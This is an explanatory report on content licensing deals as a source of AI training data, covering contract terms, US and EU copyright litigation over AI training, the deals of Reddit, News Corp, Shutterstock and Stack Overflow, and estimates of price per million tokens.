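# Content licensing deals as a source of AI training data

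## What a content license gives an AI developer that scraping does not

In a content licensing deal, an AI developer pays the owner of text, images or other material for permission to use it. These deals have multiplied since 2023. The sellers include the news agency Associated Press, the German publisher Axel Springer, the Financial Times, News Corp (which owns The Wall Street Journal), the stock-image library Shutterstock, the discussion site Reddit, and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. The buyers are mostly large developers such as OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft.

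The same developers also take text from the web without paying. A language model learns from a training corpus, the full body of text its developer trains it on. Developers measure a corpus in tokens, the units of text a model reads, which are each about three quarters of an English word. Most of those tokens come from scraping, the automated copying of web pages without a contract with their owner. A content license permits a developer to use content in stated ways for a stated time, usually for money. Since scraping is a substitute that costs almost nothing, a license is worth buying if it provides material that scraping can't reach or removes a legal risk that scraping creates.

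Most of the contracts are secret, and some sources for their prices are more reliable than others. A company may announce a figure or file it with a regulator or a court. Journalists may get a figure from unnamed sources, in which case it is a reported value that the parties have not confirmed. If there is no disclosed or reported figure, an analyst may estimate the price from the seller's accounts.

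### One archive, two routes

A newspaper might have forty years of articles, with only the last twenty-five years online and most of those articles behind a paywall. A crawler, the program that does the scraping, requests every address it can find and saves what comes back. It gets the full text of free articles, mixed with menus and advertisements, but often only the headline and opening paragraph of paywalled ones. It misses the first fifteen years, which exist only on paper or in the newspaper's own database. The newspaper can block the crawler at any time, and the developer gets corrections only if the crawler returns.

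Under a contract, a newspaper gives the developer its archive directly, either as a bulk file or through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software request data from another's. The developer gets the full text, with author, date and corrections in labeled fields, and can keep receiving new articles as the newspaper publishes them.

Once a developer has the text, licensed and scraped copies go through the same processing. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes that processing for books. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, kept its copies in a central library, copied selections from it to assemble the data for particular models, then cleaned those copies and turned them into tokens. A free-to-read article yields nearly the same tokens whether it was licensed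 or scraped, and training on them changes the model in nearly the same way. For training, a license can add material missing from the scrape and cleaner labels.

The value of a licensed archive depends on its marginal value, which is how much a model improves when the archive is added to the data the developer already has. A developer that holds trillions of tokens, including other newspapers' accounts of the same events, may gain little from one more archive. Researchers test this by ablation, in which they train otherwise matched models with and without one kind of data and compare them.

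### Training use and live access

So far the newspaper has sold training use, in which the developer uses the articles to set the model's internal parameters and the model then runs without them. Many contracts also sell live access, which lets the developer's software fetch an article when a user asks a question and draw on it, quote it or link to it in the answer. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A model that finished training in June has no information about the result of a November election in its parameters, but with live access it can report the result that night.

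A headline about a publisher "licensing its content to OpenAI" may refer to either. Rob Kelly tracked 44 deals for *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements*, a post from about mid-2025 in the newsletter Media and the Machine, and noticed that the announcements changed over time. Early sellers such as AP, Reddit and Shutterstock confirmed that developers were training on their material. Later announcements by The Washington Post and The Guardian covered summaries, quotations, links and current news inside ChatGPT, but didn't mention training. That omission does not prove that the contracts exclude training, but it does make the number of deals a poor measure of the number of training data sources.

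### The main clauses

Kelly compiled the list of terms from announcements, earnings calls and press reports, so it overrepresents terms the parties like to mention, but the same ones recur.

A license first sets out how the developer may use the content, and owners can exclude some of their holdings. News Corp, for example, kept its Factiva database and the publisher HarperCollins out of its deal with OpenAI. The contract also specifies whether the developer receives an archive once or a continuing feed. A single delivery suits training, because old text remains useful for that purpose, but live access to news depends on a continuing feed.

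Nearly all the deals whose terms are known are non-exclusive, so a license gives the developer no advantage over a rival that buys the same content. Some early sellers also protected themselves against underpricing. AP, for example, can reportedly reset its terms with OpenAI if another publisher gets better ones.

Attribution clauses govern the use of logos, source names and links. They suit live access, where the software can identify the article it has just fetched. They are much harder to honor for training use, because a trained model does not contain a record of which source each piece of information came from.

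Terms run from one-off transactions to six years. When a term ends, a developer can shut off a feed and delete files, but deletion does not undo training. A careful contract would therefore need to specify whether the developer may keep selling models it trained during the term, and whether it may train new ones on copies it still holds. Kelly's seven deal points include the length of the term but do not cover either question. If developers may keep their trained models, a five-year training license is in effect permanent for any model trained during it, and the seller's leverage at renewal comes from new material and live access.

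Payment usually combines a fixed fee with a variable one. Usage fees suit live access because each fetch can be counted, whereas a model drawing on its parameters produces no comparable event. CJR's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025) describes several such schemes, including a pool of money that the AI search company Perplexity divides among publishers according to how often its users and software agents access their pages. Some developers also pay partly in credits for their own software. These credits presumably cost the developer less than their face value, and a reported total that includes them overstates the cash paid.

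### What is proprietary about a public web page

The newspaper's paywalled and offline articles are "proprietary" in the ordinary sense that outsiders can't read them without the owner's consent. But anyone could read the posts on Reddit and Stack Overflow, and crawlers had copied them for years. Users wrote these posts, not the sites. Reddit's users keep the copyright in what they post and license it to the company. Stack Overflow's contributors publish under a Creative Commons license that lets anyone reuse their answers with attribution, as long as any adaptations are shared on the same terms.

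A forum or question-and-answer site that licenses its content sells permission, meaning a promise not to sue or block the buyer. It also sells data showing which reply answers which comment, how readers voted, and which answer the questioner accepted. A crawler can reconstruct some of this from the pages, but slowly and with gaps. The site can also deliver new posts within moments and notify the buyer of deletions.

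Publishers have less leverage when selling text that developers already hold. Karen Rønde, who heads the collective that licenses content for nearly all Danish news publishers, told the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford, that OpenAI and Google, the developer of Gemini, do not dispute having trained on Danish articles but will not pay for it. This is one side's account of a negotiation, though it fits the developers' incentives. Publishers have responded by trying to attach terms to public pages. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard launched in 2025, lets a site set machine-readable conditions for visiting bots instead of only admitting or blocking them. A linked collective had about 1,500 media members when the Reuters Institute described it in 2026, but its plan to offer one blanket license for all their content was not yet active.

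### Why the law sets the value of going without

Suppose a developer can scrape an archive for almost nothing but estimates a 20% chance that a court will later make it pay the owner $100 million. Ignoring legal costs, it should be willing to pay up to $20 million for a license that removes this risk, plus whatever the material it can't scrape is worth to it. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies generally. If the courts settle that scraping for training is lawful, the developer will have reason to pay only for better access.

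Actual exposure can be far larger. The news publishers suing OpenAI assert claims over 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). US statutory damages ordinarily start at $750 per work, which would come to $8.1 billion if a court found infringement and accepted every work as separately eligible, both of which the defendants have good reason to contest.

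AI developers' main defense is fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying of copyrighted work without permission or payment. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the work's potential market or value. Under the purpose factor, they ask whether the use is transformative, meaning it does something new with the work instead of substituting for it. Under the market factor, they must decide whether an unpaid license fee counts as harm.

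In the European Union, the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access copy works for text and data mining unless the owner has expressly reserved that right, using machine-readable means for online content. Many read this exception as covering AI training. Rønde's collective, which sued OpenAI in February 2026, alleges that the company gave publishers no way to opt out until at least the summer of 2023.

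### How US courts have treated the unpaid fee

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* came first. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to train a search engine for court opinions, but Thomson Reuters, whose Westlaw service sells legal research, refused it a license. Ross then paid a contractor for about 25,000 training memos, and the contractor's staff took many of the memos' questions from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected the fair use defense. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*, he found that Ross's use was not transformative and that it harmed both the existing market for Westlaw and a potential market for licensing Westlaw's content as AI training data.

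Four months later, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, it did not. Authors had sued Anthropic for training Claude on their books, some of which it had bought and scanned and millions of which it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the training was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, but keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Alsup accepted that a market for training licenses might develop but wrote, in a passage Kilpatrick quotes, that it "is not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit." Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* objects that such a market already existed and that the court ignored it. Anthropic settled in August 2025, so no appeals court will review Alsup's reasoning in that case. Hogan Lovells' *Bartz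 et al. v. Anthropic PBC* notes that the settlement covers only past liability for pirated works.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), another suit by book authors. According to Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case, but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge*, Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on book licenses, and Mark Zuckerberg approved the use of unlicensed copies when talks stalled in spring 2023. Chhabria refused to count the lost license fees as harm. In a passage that Finnegan excerpts, the judge reasoned that if the market includes fees for the use in dispute, the owner will show harm in every case. Chhabria was more receptive to the theory of market dilution, in which a model harms authors by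 flooding the market with competing works. These plaintiffs had barely argued it, but Chhabria expected that others with better evidence would often win.

The judges disagreed about licensing fees because they assessed the purpose factor of fair use differently. Bibas saw a rival building a substitute for Westlaw, so he treated training licenses as a market the owner could claim. Alsup and Chhabria considered the use transformative and concluded that the owner was not entitled to fees for it.

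### Where the cases stand in December 2026

On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed the decision against Ross. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) treats the dispute as an ordinary copyright case in which a would-be direct competitor used the material for a highly similar purpose. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reads the opinion as ruling out fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The panel's summary of its holding is much narrower and does not mention such a market. Ross's software was also not generative and only returned passages from existing opinions. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*, the court refused a rehearing on December 2 and Ross plans to petition the Supreme Court.

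The case with the most at stake for news licensing is still undecided. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and since April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan has handled the suit together with about a dozen others. The parties asked in September 2026 for a decision without trial, and on November 6 Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The US government backs the fair use defense. By late November, both sides in the authors' part of the litigation had finished their briefs and were waiting for a hearing date (Authors Guild, 2026, *Fair Use Goes to the Judge*). The law professor Sag (2026) writes in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that Stein's decision will be the first anywhere on news publishers' claims.

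A developer that wins on training may still need licenses for live access, because courts could well rule differently on the two. The publishers challenge them as separate uses (PayAuthors, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026). Rijo reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side, told Stein that training was likely fair use but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not. Alsup's ruling would not protect fetching and reproducing pages, since the plaintiffs in *Bartz* never alleged that Claude had shown users infringing text.

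### The circularity problem

Chhabria's objection raises a problem that better evidence can't solve. An owner who claims to have lost a fee because the developer copied the work without paying is assuming that the developer owed the fee, which is what the court has to decide.

Courts have two ways to avoid this problem, and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court above Stein, has used both. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), on a company's photocopying of journal articles, it counted lost license fees, but only for markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. A working system for paying fees to photocopy articles already existed. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), on a searchable database of scanned books, it refused to count lost fees for a transformative use. Alsup relied partly on *HathiTrust*. *Texaco* is better for the publishers, because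 every signed deal helps to show that a market exists.

The deals can therefore also serve as evidence in court. If a developer pays one publisher to avoid a lawsuit, another can cite the payment as proof of a market that unlicensed copying destroys. In a brief before Stein, the Human Consent Foundation and Creative Artists Agency argue that training licenses are workable. They take no side, though Hendrix points out that their argument favors the plaintiffs. Developers can answer that they were paying for closed archives, live access or an end to legal threats, none of which implies that training alone requires a fee. When one price covers everything, an outsider can't tell how much of it was for training, so the contract doesn't show what the training data is worth.

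## What filings, announcements and press reports show about individual deals

The best evidence of a deal's price comes from the reports that publicly traded companies must file with securities regulators, because a company can be punished for false statements in them and investors can sue. Statements on quarterly earnings calls carry similar risks, though executives can decline to answer analysts' questions. Filings and calls usually give totals for a whole line of business, not the price of one contract.

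Joint announcements are good evidence that a deal exists and of the uses the parties want to publicize, but they seldom include a price. Most prices for individual deals are reported figures from unnamed sources, who may have seen the contract but may also want the deal to look large or small. Repeating such a figure does not make it more reliable. For example, the $60 million a year that Google is said to pay Reddit goes back to a February 2024 Reuters report, and Fischer (2026), in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*, still described it as reported in October 2026.

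| Seller | Buyer | Date | Sum | Duration | Uses covered | Source type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP | OpenAI | July 2023 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Training on part of the text archive | Joint announcement |
| Shutterstock | OpenAI | July 2023 | Undisclosed | 6 years | Training on images, video, music and their labels | Company announcement |
| Axel Springer | OpenAI | December 2023 | Tens of millions of euros | 3 years | Training and live access | Joint announcement; sum and duration reported |
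| Reddit | Several | January 2024 | $203 million in total | 2 to 3 years | Data access, including for training | Securities filing |
| Reddit | Google | February 2024 | $60 million a year | Undisclosed | Training and live access | Company announcement; sum reported |
| Stack Overflow | Google | February 2024 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Answers for Google's coding assistant | Joint announcement |
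| Financial Times | OpenAI | April 2024 | $5–10 million, period unclear | Undisclosed | Live access and model improvement | Joint announcement; sum reported |
| Stack Overflow | OpenAI | May 2024 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Model improvement and live access | Joint announcement |
| Reddit | OpenAI | May 2024 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Live access; training not mentioned | Joint announcement |
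| News Corp | OpenAI | May 2024 | Over $250 million, partly credits | 5 years | Live access and product improvement | Joint announcement; sum and duration reported |
| New York Times | Amazon | May 2025 | $20–25 million a year | Several years | Training and live access | Joint announcement; sum reported |

### Reddit's first contracts

Reddit is the best-documented seller because it began licensing its data just before it first sold shares to the public, in March 2024, and had to describe the contracts in its prospectus, the document that informs investors before such a sale. According to Fortune (2024), Reddit disclosed that in January 2024 it had signed data licensing contracts worth a total of $203 million, with terms of two to three years. It expected at least $66.4 million in revenue from them in 2024.

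Those are totals for all the buyers. According to 404 Media's summary of the Reuters report, Google's price was $60 million a year for content to train its AI models. That is consistent with Reddit's totals, since $60 million is about nine-tenths of the minimum Reddit expected for 2024, and over three years it would account for $180 million of the $203 million. If the report is right, Google accounted for nearly all of the licensing business that Reddit presented to investors in its IPO.

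The OpenAI deal followed in May 2024, so the $203 million does not include it. OpenAI gained access to Reddit's data API, including new posts as they appear, and became an advertising partner of Reddit. The companies described how Reddit content would appear in ChatGPT but did not mention training or disclose a price.

Reddit's licensing revenue has grown since then, though from a small base. The company reports licensing fees under "other revenue," which covers everything it earns outside advertising. Dataconomy puts other revenue at $28.1 million for the second quarter of 2024 and $35 million for the same quarter of 2025. It reached $48 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 35% in a year, according to *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026). Advertising brought in $847 million that quarter. Other revenue's share of the total fell from 6.2% to 5.4% over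 that year, so licensing has been growing more slowly than Reddit's revenue as a whole.

### Reddit's unfinished renewal

Contracts signed in January 2024 for two to three years end between January 2026 and January 2027. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Reddit was exploring a new deal with Google. On July 22, 2026, Reddit's shares fell on reports that the company would not extend Google's license to train on its content, according to International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026).

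On Reddit's July 30 earnings call, one analyst said the deals would come up for renewal early in the first quarter of 2027, according to the company's transcript (Reddit, 2026). Another asked Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, whether there was any scenario in which Reddit would not be licensing data to Google and OpenAI the following year. Huffman replied that "the range of outcomes is wide" and that the deals "aren't binary." He said buyers use Reddit's content for training, for post-training (the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model converses), for grounding answers in fetched sources, and as a search index. He added that more companies had become interested in the data over the past year, for different uses and at different scales.

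Besides a fee, Reddit executives including chief operating officer Jen Wong want chatbots to show users when an answer draws on Reddit and to send them to the site, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). If Google agreed to send visitors to Reddit as part of a renewed deal, a lower fee would not prove that the data had lost value.

Google also has leverage, because its search engine sends Reddit many of its casual visitors. Huffman told analysts that Reddit's relationship with Google predates the license and that training, search links and AI-written search summaries are "all independent decisions." That would let Reddit withdraw permission for training and stay in search results, if Google agrees to separate the two.

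On July 31, the day after the call, Reddit's shares fell 21% to $140.67. The Straits Times, carrying a Bloomberg story, attributes the fall to the lack of new licensing deals. Rich Greenfield, an analyst at LightShed Partners, had told Huffman on the call that investors saw a "user problem," and PPC Land, an advertising trade site, blamed fears about search traffic. With about 207 million shares, Reddit lost roughly $7.7 billion in market value, or 45 times its annual other revenue at that quarter's pace. Licensing is unlikely to be the only cause of so large a fall, because anyone who sold purely over licensing must have expected far larger deals than Reddit had ever signed.

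Reddit's October results showed other revenue growing faster than in the second quarter, yet its shares fell 29.2%, according to Insider Monkey's *Reddit’s Ad Sales Grew 54% as U.S. Daily Users Fell*. Trader-Zeitung's *Reddit erlebt seinen stärksten Tagesverlust!* (2026) calls this the company's largest one-day loss. Reddit had just warned that its daily users could fall by a low-double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter if visits from search kept declining.

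### Closing the free routes

While the negotiations continued, Reddit made its content harder to get without a contract. It planned to keep existing agreements but end its RSS feeds (machine-readable lists of new posts) in November 2026 and its older public data API in March 2027, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026).

On October 29 Reddit announced that it would become a primarily logged-in site. Huffman told Fischer that the change was meant to improve the experience for users, strengthen the advertising business and protect against scraping. The company said that most unauthorized scraping takes content anyone can see without logging in. Reddit will test the change outside the United States first. The homepage will stay open, and people who arrive from a search engine or a shared link will still see the page they came for, so a determined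 crawler may keep some access.

Fischer reports that Reddit will keep licensing its content. A login requirement should help it charge more, because crawling the site without a license would yield less, but it doesn't affect what crawlers have already copied. Reddit had 26 billion posts and comments in July and was adding about a billion a quarter. At that rate, a year of new material equals about 15% of the archive, and a developer would have the most trouble getting that new material elsewhere.

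By early December 2026, Reddit had not announced a renewal with Google or OpenAI. A renewal would be the best test of what its content is worth to a buyer that has already trained on it.

### OpenAI's deals with news publishers

In July 2023, AP became the first major news organization to make a content licensing deal with OpenAI. OpenAI licensed part of AP's text archive, and AP gained access to OpenAI's technology and expertise.

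Axel Springer, which owns Politico, Business Insider and the German newspapers Bild and Die Welt, signed a deal with OpenAI in December 2023. The deal allowed ChatGPT to summarize the publisher's articles, including paywalled ones, with links to the originals. The parties also said explicitly that OpenAI would use the content for training. Journalists put the price at tens of millions of euros over three years.

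The Financial Times and OpenAI were vaguer about training. In April 2024 they said that ChatGPT would show attributed summaries and quotations from the newspaper, and that incorporating its journalism would make OpenAI's models more useful. The second statement could include training, though it doesn't use the word. The reported price is $5 million to $10 million, but it is unclear whether this is per year or for the whole contract. A yearly fee of that size would be a tenth to a fifth of News Corp's yearly average, while the same amount spread over several years would be very small for one of the world's leading business newspapers.

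News Corp's May 2024 deal is the largest reported one between OpenAI and a news publisher. It covers current and archived articles from The Wall Street Journal, The Times of London, The Australian and other titles. OpenAI may show the material in answers and use it to improve its products, which could include training. The Journal reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, including credits for OpenAI's technology. News Corp owns the Journal, so its reporters may have been better informed than most, but neither company confirmed the figure. It averages more than $50 million a year, and an unknown part of that is credits rather than cash.

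### Stack Overflow and its contributors

Stack Overflow sold access to an archive that it had published in full for years as a free download, under the same Creative Commons terms as its website. Google licensed the content in February 2024 for the version of Gemini that helps programmers on its cloud service, and OpenAI licensed it in May. Both companies receive questions, answers and votes in structured form through an API. OpenAI also agreed to credit Stack Overflow in ChatGPT.

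Some people who had written the answers objected. They had contributed for free to help other programmers, and the company was now selling their work to developers whose chatbots might replace the site. A few tried to withdraw their contributions by deleting or overwriting them. After one programmer replaced several highly rated answers with a protest message, moderators restored the originals and suspended the account for a week. The site's rules prohibit removing answers that others find useful, and contributors grant a license they can't revoke.

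The protest could not have kept much of the old archive from the buyers, because copies were already circulating. It was a greater threat to the supply of new answers. A forum can license existing posts without its users' cooperation, but a continuing feed is worth buying only if users keep writing.

### Shutterstock and the price of training alone

Shutterstock's deals show most clearly what developers pay for training. An image generator makes new pictures from what it learned in training, so live access plays little part in the price. Shutterstock has supplied OpenAI with images since 2021, and in July 2023 the two companies signed a new six-year agreement covering images, video, music and the descriptions attached to them.

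Shutterstock put its revenue from AI licensing at $104 million for 2023 and expected $138 million for 2024. The 2023 figure was about 12% of its total revenue of about $875 million. That is more than double the share of Reddit's revenue that now comes from all sources other than advertising. Shutterstock's finance chief told Reuters in 2024 that its deals with large technology companies had started at $25 million to $50 million each, and that most had since expanded. Two to four deals of that size would account for its AI licensing revenue in 2023.

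The $138 million was a forecast, and it is hard to check against Shutterstock's regular accounts, which combine AI fees with other products in a line called Data, Distribution, and Services. The example also has limited relevance to text. Shutterstock's images come with descriptions and clear rights, while the copies that crawlers find on the open web may be small, watermarked or badly labeled.

### Whether demand lasted

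Several large buyers signed deals after 2024 without offering less than earlier buyers had, which suggests that the deals of 2023 and 2024 were more than a brief reaction to legal fear. In May 2025 The New York Times, already well into its suit against OpenAI, licensed its journalism to Amazon for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. The companies said Amazon would train its models on the articles as well as show excerpts from them.

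Meta has since agreed to pay News Corp up to a reported $50 million a year, about what OpenAI pays on average. The similar sums suggest that Meta valued News Corp's content about as highly as OpenAI, which had no exclusive right to it. The comparison is loose, because Meta's sum is a maximum and OpenAI's includes credits. Condé Nast, the publisher of Vogue and The New Yorker, has also made a deal with Meta.

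Renewals are better evidence of what content is worth to a buyer than first sales, because the buyer has already used it. Future, a British publisher of specialist magazines and websites, renewed its agreement with OpenAI in December 2026, two years after the first one. The first agreement brought Future's articles into ChatGPT with attribution and links, so the renewal mainly shows that OpenAI still wants live access. AP's deal with Google in January 2025 was also for live access, in the form of a feed of current news for Gemini. The evidence that developers still pay to train on text is weaker, and the best example is Amazon's contract with the Times.

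### Why the sums do not give a price for training data

An outsider can use Reddit's accounts to estimate only an upper limit on what OpenAI pays it. Reddit (2025) reported $36 million of other revenue for the third quarter of 2025. If Google was paying its reported $60 million a year in even installments, $15 million of that came from Google. OpenAI and everyone else then paid at most $21 million, equivalent to $84 million a year.

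This ceiling is too high by an unknown amount, because the line includes more than AI developers' fees. Reddit's *Q4 24 Shareholder Letter* announced a content license with Intercontinental Exchange, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, for financial data products. Reddit's annual report for 2024 names its "user economy" as another source of revenue outside advertising. Reddit has also not said how each buyer's payment divides among the four uses that Huffman listed.

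The volume of data is even harder to find. Reddit, which was trying to sell its content, told investors that this content was "a foundational part" of how many leading language models had been trained. It also counted more than 16 billion comments on the site at the end of 2023, which measures how much was on offer. A buyer might train on all of it, discard most of it as repetitive or low-quality, or use a small selection in post-training. None of the sellers' filings discloses how much licensed material entered any model, and the sellers may not know.

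## What collections of deals and price estimates show about scale and value

A single contract shows little about the market as a whole, so several people have compiled lists of deals. Rob Kelly's list grew from 44 deals in mid-2025 to 91 in June 2026 and 99 by September. *AI Content Licensing Deals* (Kelly, 2026) gives the June counts by year, buyer and seller.

OpenAI is the buyer in 24 of the 91 deals, almost twice as many as Microsoft or Meta. News publishers are the sellers in 48, music and audio companies in 16, and image and video companies in 12.

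The yearly counts are rough. Kelly gives 12 deals for 2023 and 28 for 2024, mentions a dip in 2025 and projects 36 for 2026. That leaves 51 of the listed deals for 2025 and the first half of 2026. If 2025 had fewer than 28, the first half of 2026 had at least 24, and a total of 36 for the year would mean a slowdown in the second half. The list shows that new deals keep coming, but it doesn't establish Kelly's claim that the market is accelerating.

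Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) collected 73 public deals in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* and found no published price for 57 of them. The published prices add up to $677.3 million. This total is not annual spending, because the contracts run for different lengths of time. News Corp's reported $250 million from OpenAI would be more than a third of the total.

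Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, charted 78 deals and sorted the market by how buyers and sellers set prices. In most large deals, the buyer pays a fixed fee for access over a limited time. Other sellers charge by the unit: $5,000 per book at HarperCollins, €0.30 to €2 per music track, or $1 to $4 per minute of video. Buyers also commission new data. Free public datasets hold prices down because buyers can use them instead. The paper cites News Corp as earning a premium for exclusivity, but Meta has since agreed to pay for News Corp's content too.

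All three lists draw on announcements and press reports, so where they agree, they may just be repeating the same sources.

### What the lists leave out

JC Cangilla, who used to negotiate content deals for Meta, told Kelly that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. That would mean 4,550 to 9,100 private deals alongside Kelly's 91 public deals. This is one insider's guess, but public deals would still be a small minority if it were ten times too high. Anthropic, for example, has never disclosed a content license, though Marty Pesis of the data provider Troveo thinks it has bought some privately.

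Lists of public deals also probably overstate the typical price and the share of news, and understate the variety of what developers buy. A listed company has reason to announce a large payment, and an AI developer has reason to announce a deal with a famous newspaper. Neither gains much by publicizing a small purchase, such as the database of dog barks that an AI company bought from Pesis.

Selection can also hide price trends. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, said in December 2024 that the value of these deals was "plummeting," according to Digiday's *What The Washington Post’s deal with OpenAI says about the future*. He could still be right despite the large sums that Amazon and Meta later agreed to pay, because prices for smaller publishers could have fallen without anyone reporting it.

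Even the number of public deals depends on what counts as a deal. Kelly counts 24 OpenAI deals across all kinds of content. Rande Price (2026), in *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace*, summarizes a report in which the Open Markets Institute, an advocacy group, counted about 35 publishers with OpenAI deals. OpenAI (2025) counted more than 20 news publishers with over 160 outlets.

### Whether training is fading from contracts

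Live access has become more common in deals. Kelly counts 2 deals with live access or attribution in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and projects 34 for 2026, nearly all of the deals expected that year.

A decline in training deals is harder to show. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Kelly estimates that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, and that roughly 40% to 50% of deals now emphasize it. A contract can include training without emphasizing it, so the two figures measure different things. Kelly does not think training deals are finished.

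The Washington Post's April 2025 deal with OpenAI is a common example of the shift. Its announcement promised only that ChatGPT would "display summaries, quotes, and links to original reporting." When Digiday asked OpenAI whether its deals had changed, a spokesperson described a direct feed of publishers' articles for search and added that post-training helps make answers about a publisher's content more accurate. Post-training changes a model's parameters, so OpenAI may train on some partners' articles without mentioning it in the announcement.

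Developers have a legal reason to avoid describing a deal as payment for training data. Aaron Rubin, a licensing lawyer at Gunderson Dettmer, told Digiday that paying for such data now could look like "an implicit admission" that a developer should have paid all along.

Google's recent negotiations suggest that buyers still want training rights. In June 2026, Google was inviting publishers to join a pilot program for AI-written article overviews in Google News and Gemini. The Information lists The Washington Post among the program's first partners. According to PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* (2026), Google also asked participants for broad rights that could include training. Publishers that refused to join would eventually lose the annual fee they receive for appearing in Google News. This account rests on one unnamed source quoted by The Information.

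Google's News AI pilot had grown to 400 publications by October, according to the company's *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026) reports that Google pays them for the delivery and use of their content to develop new AI features. That wording could cover training but does not confirm it.

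*Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) describes a Google pilot that pays publishers separately for live use, when their content contributes "significantly" to an AI answer. Participants see a monthly sum but not how Google calculated it.

### A price per million tokens

Estimating a price per token makes it possible to compare deals for a forum, a newspaper group and a collection of books, though the parties may never have calculated one. The estimates here assume that the whole fee pays for training and that the buyer receives the whole archive. Reddit and News Corp also sold live access, so the first assumption makes the estimates for their deals too high. The second makes an estimate too low if the buyer received only part of the archive.

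Reddit's archive held about 17 billion posts and comments at the end of 2023, according to its draft prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024). If each item averages 40 tokens, or about 30 words, the archive holds 0.68 trillion tokens. Google's reported $60 million a year then comes to about $88 per million tokens.

The size of News Corp's licensed archive is not public. Five million articles averaging 750 words would hold about 5 billion tokens, and an archive ten times larger would hold 50 billion.

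| Content | Payment | Status of payment | Assumed volume | Estimated price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 20 tokens per item | $60 million a year | Reported | 0.34 trillion tokens | $176 |
| Reddit, 40 tokens per item | $60 million a year | Reported | 0.68 trillion tokens | $88 |
| Reddit, 80 tokens per item | $60 million a year | Reported | 1.36 trillion tokens | $44 |
| News Corp, larger archive | $50 million a year, partly credits | Reported | 50 billion tokens | $1,000 |
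| News Corp, smaller archive | $50 million a year, partly credits | Reported | 5 billion tokens | $10,000 |
| Books in the *Bartz* settlement | About $3,000 per book | Court settlement | 100,000 tokens per book | $30,000 |
| HarperCollins books | $5,000 per book | Reported | 100,000 tokens per book | $50,000 |

The Reddit and News Corp figures each cover one year of a longer contract. A developer that paid for three years of Reddit's archive but trained on it only once would have spent about $265 per million tokens, not counting new posts. By the same calculation, News Corp's five-year contract would cost $5,000 to $50,000 per million tokens.

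Google may also have already had the old posts and paid mainly for new ones. According to Reddit, its users wrote an average of 1.2 million posts and 7.5 million comments a day in 2023. If each averaged 40 tokens, that would be about 127 billion tokens a year, which would raise the price to about $470 per million tokens.

In *Bartz*, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The payment covers only past piracy, so it is not a license fee. The amount per book is four times the usual $750 minimum for statutory damages and does not reflect how much a book improves a model. HarperCollins's $5,000 is a better guide to what a willing buyer pays, but the books in its program may not be typical.

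The highest estimate is more than a thousand times the lowest. Uncertainty about archive sizes can't explain the whole difference, because Reddit's highest estimate, $176, is still below News Corp's lowest, $1,000. Even if all of Reddit's fee was for training, more than four-fifths of News Corp's would have to be for something else to close this smaller gap.

The spread implies that tokens have no going rate. Book publishers charge by the title, while newspapers negotiate over a package that includes paywalled articles, current news and the risk of a lawsuit. So multiplying the size of a corpus by any one of these prices would not show what it would cost a developer.

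### How much of a corpus licenses could supply

The volumes are easier to compare than the prices. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Reddit's whole archive would be about 2% of that if items average 40 tokens, about 1% if they average 20, and about 4% if they average 80. News Corp's archive would be between 0.015% and 0.15%.

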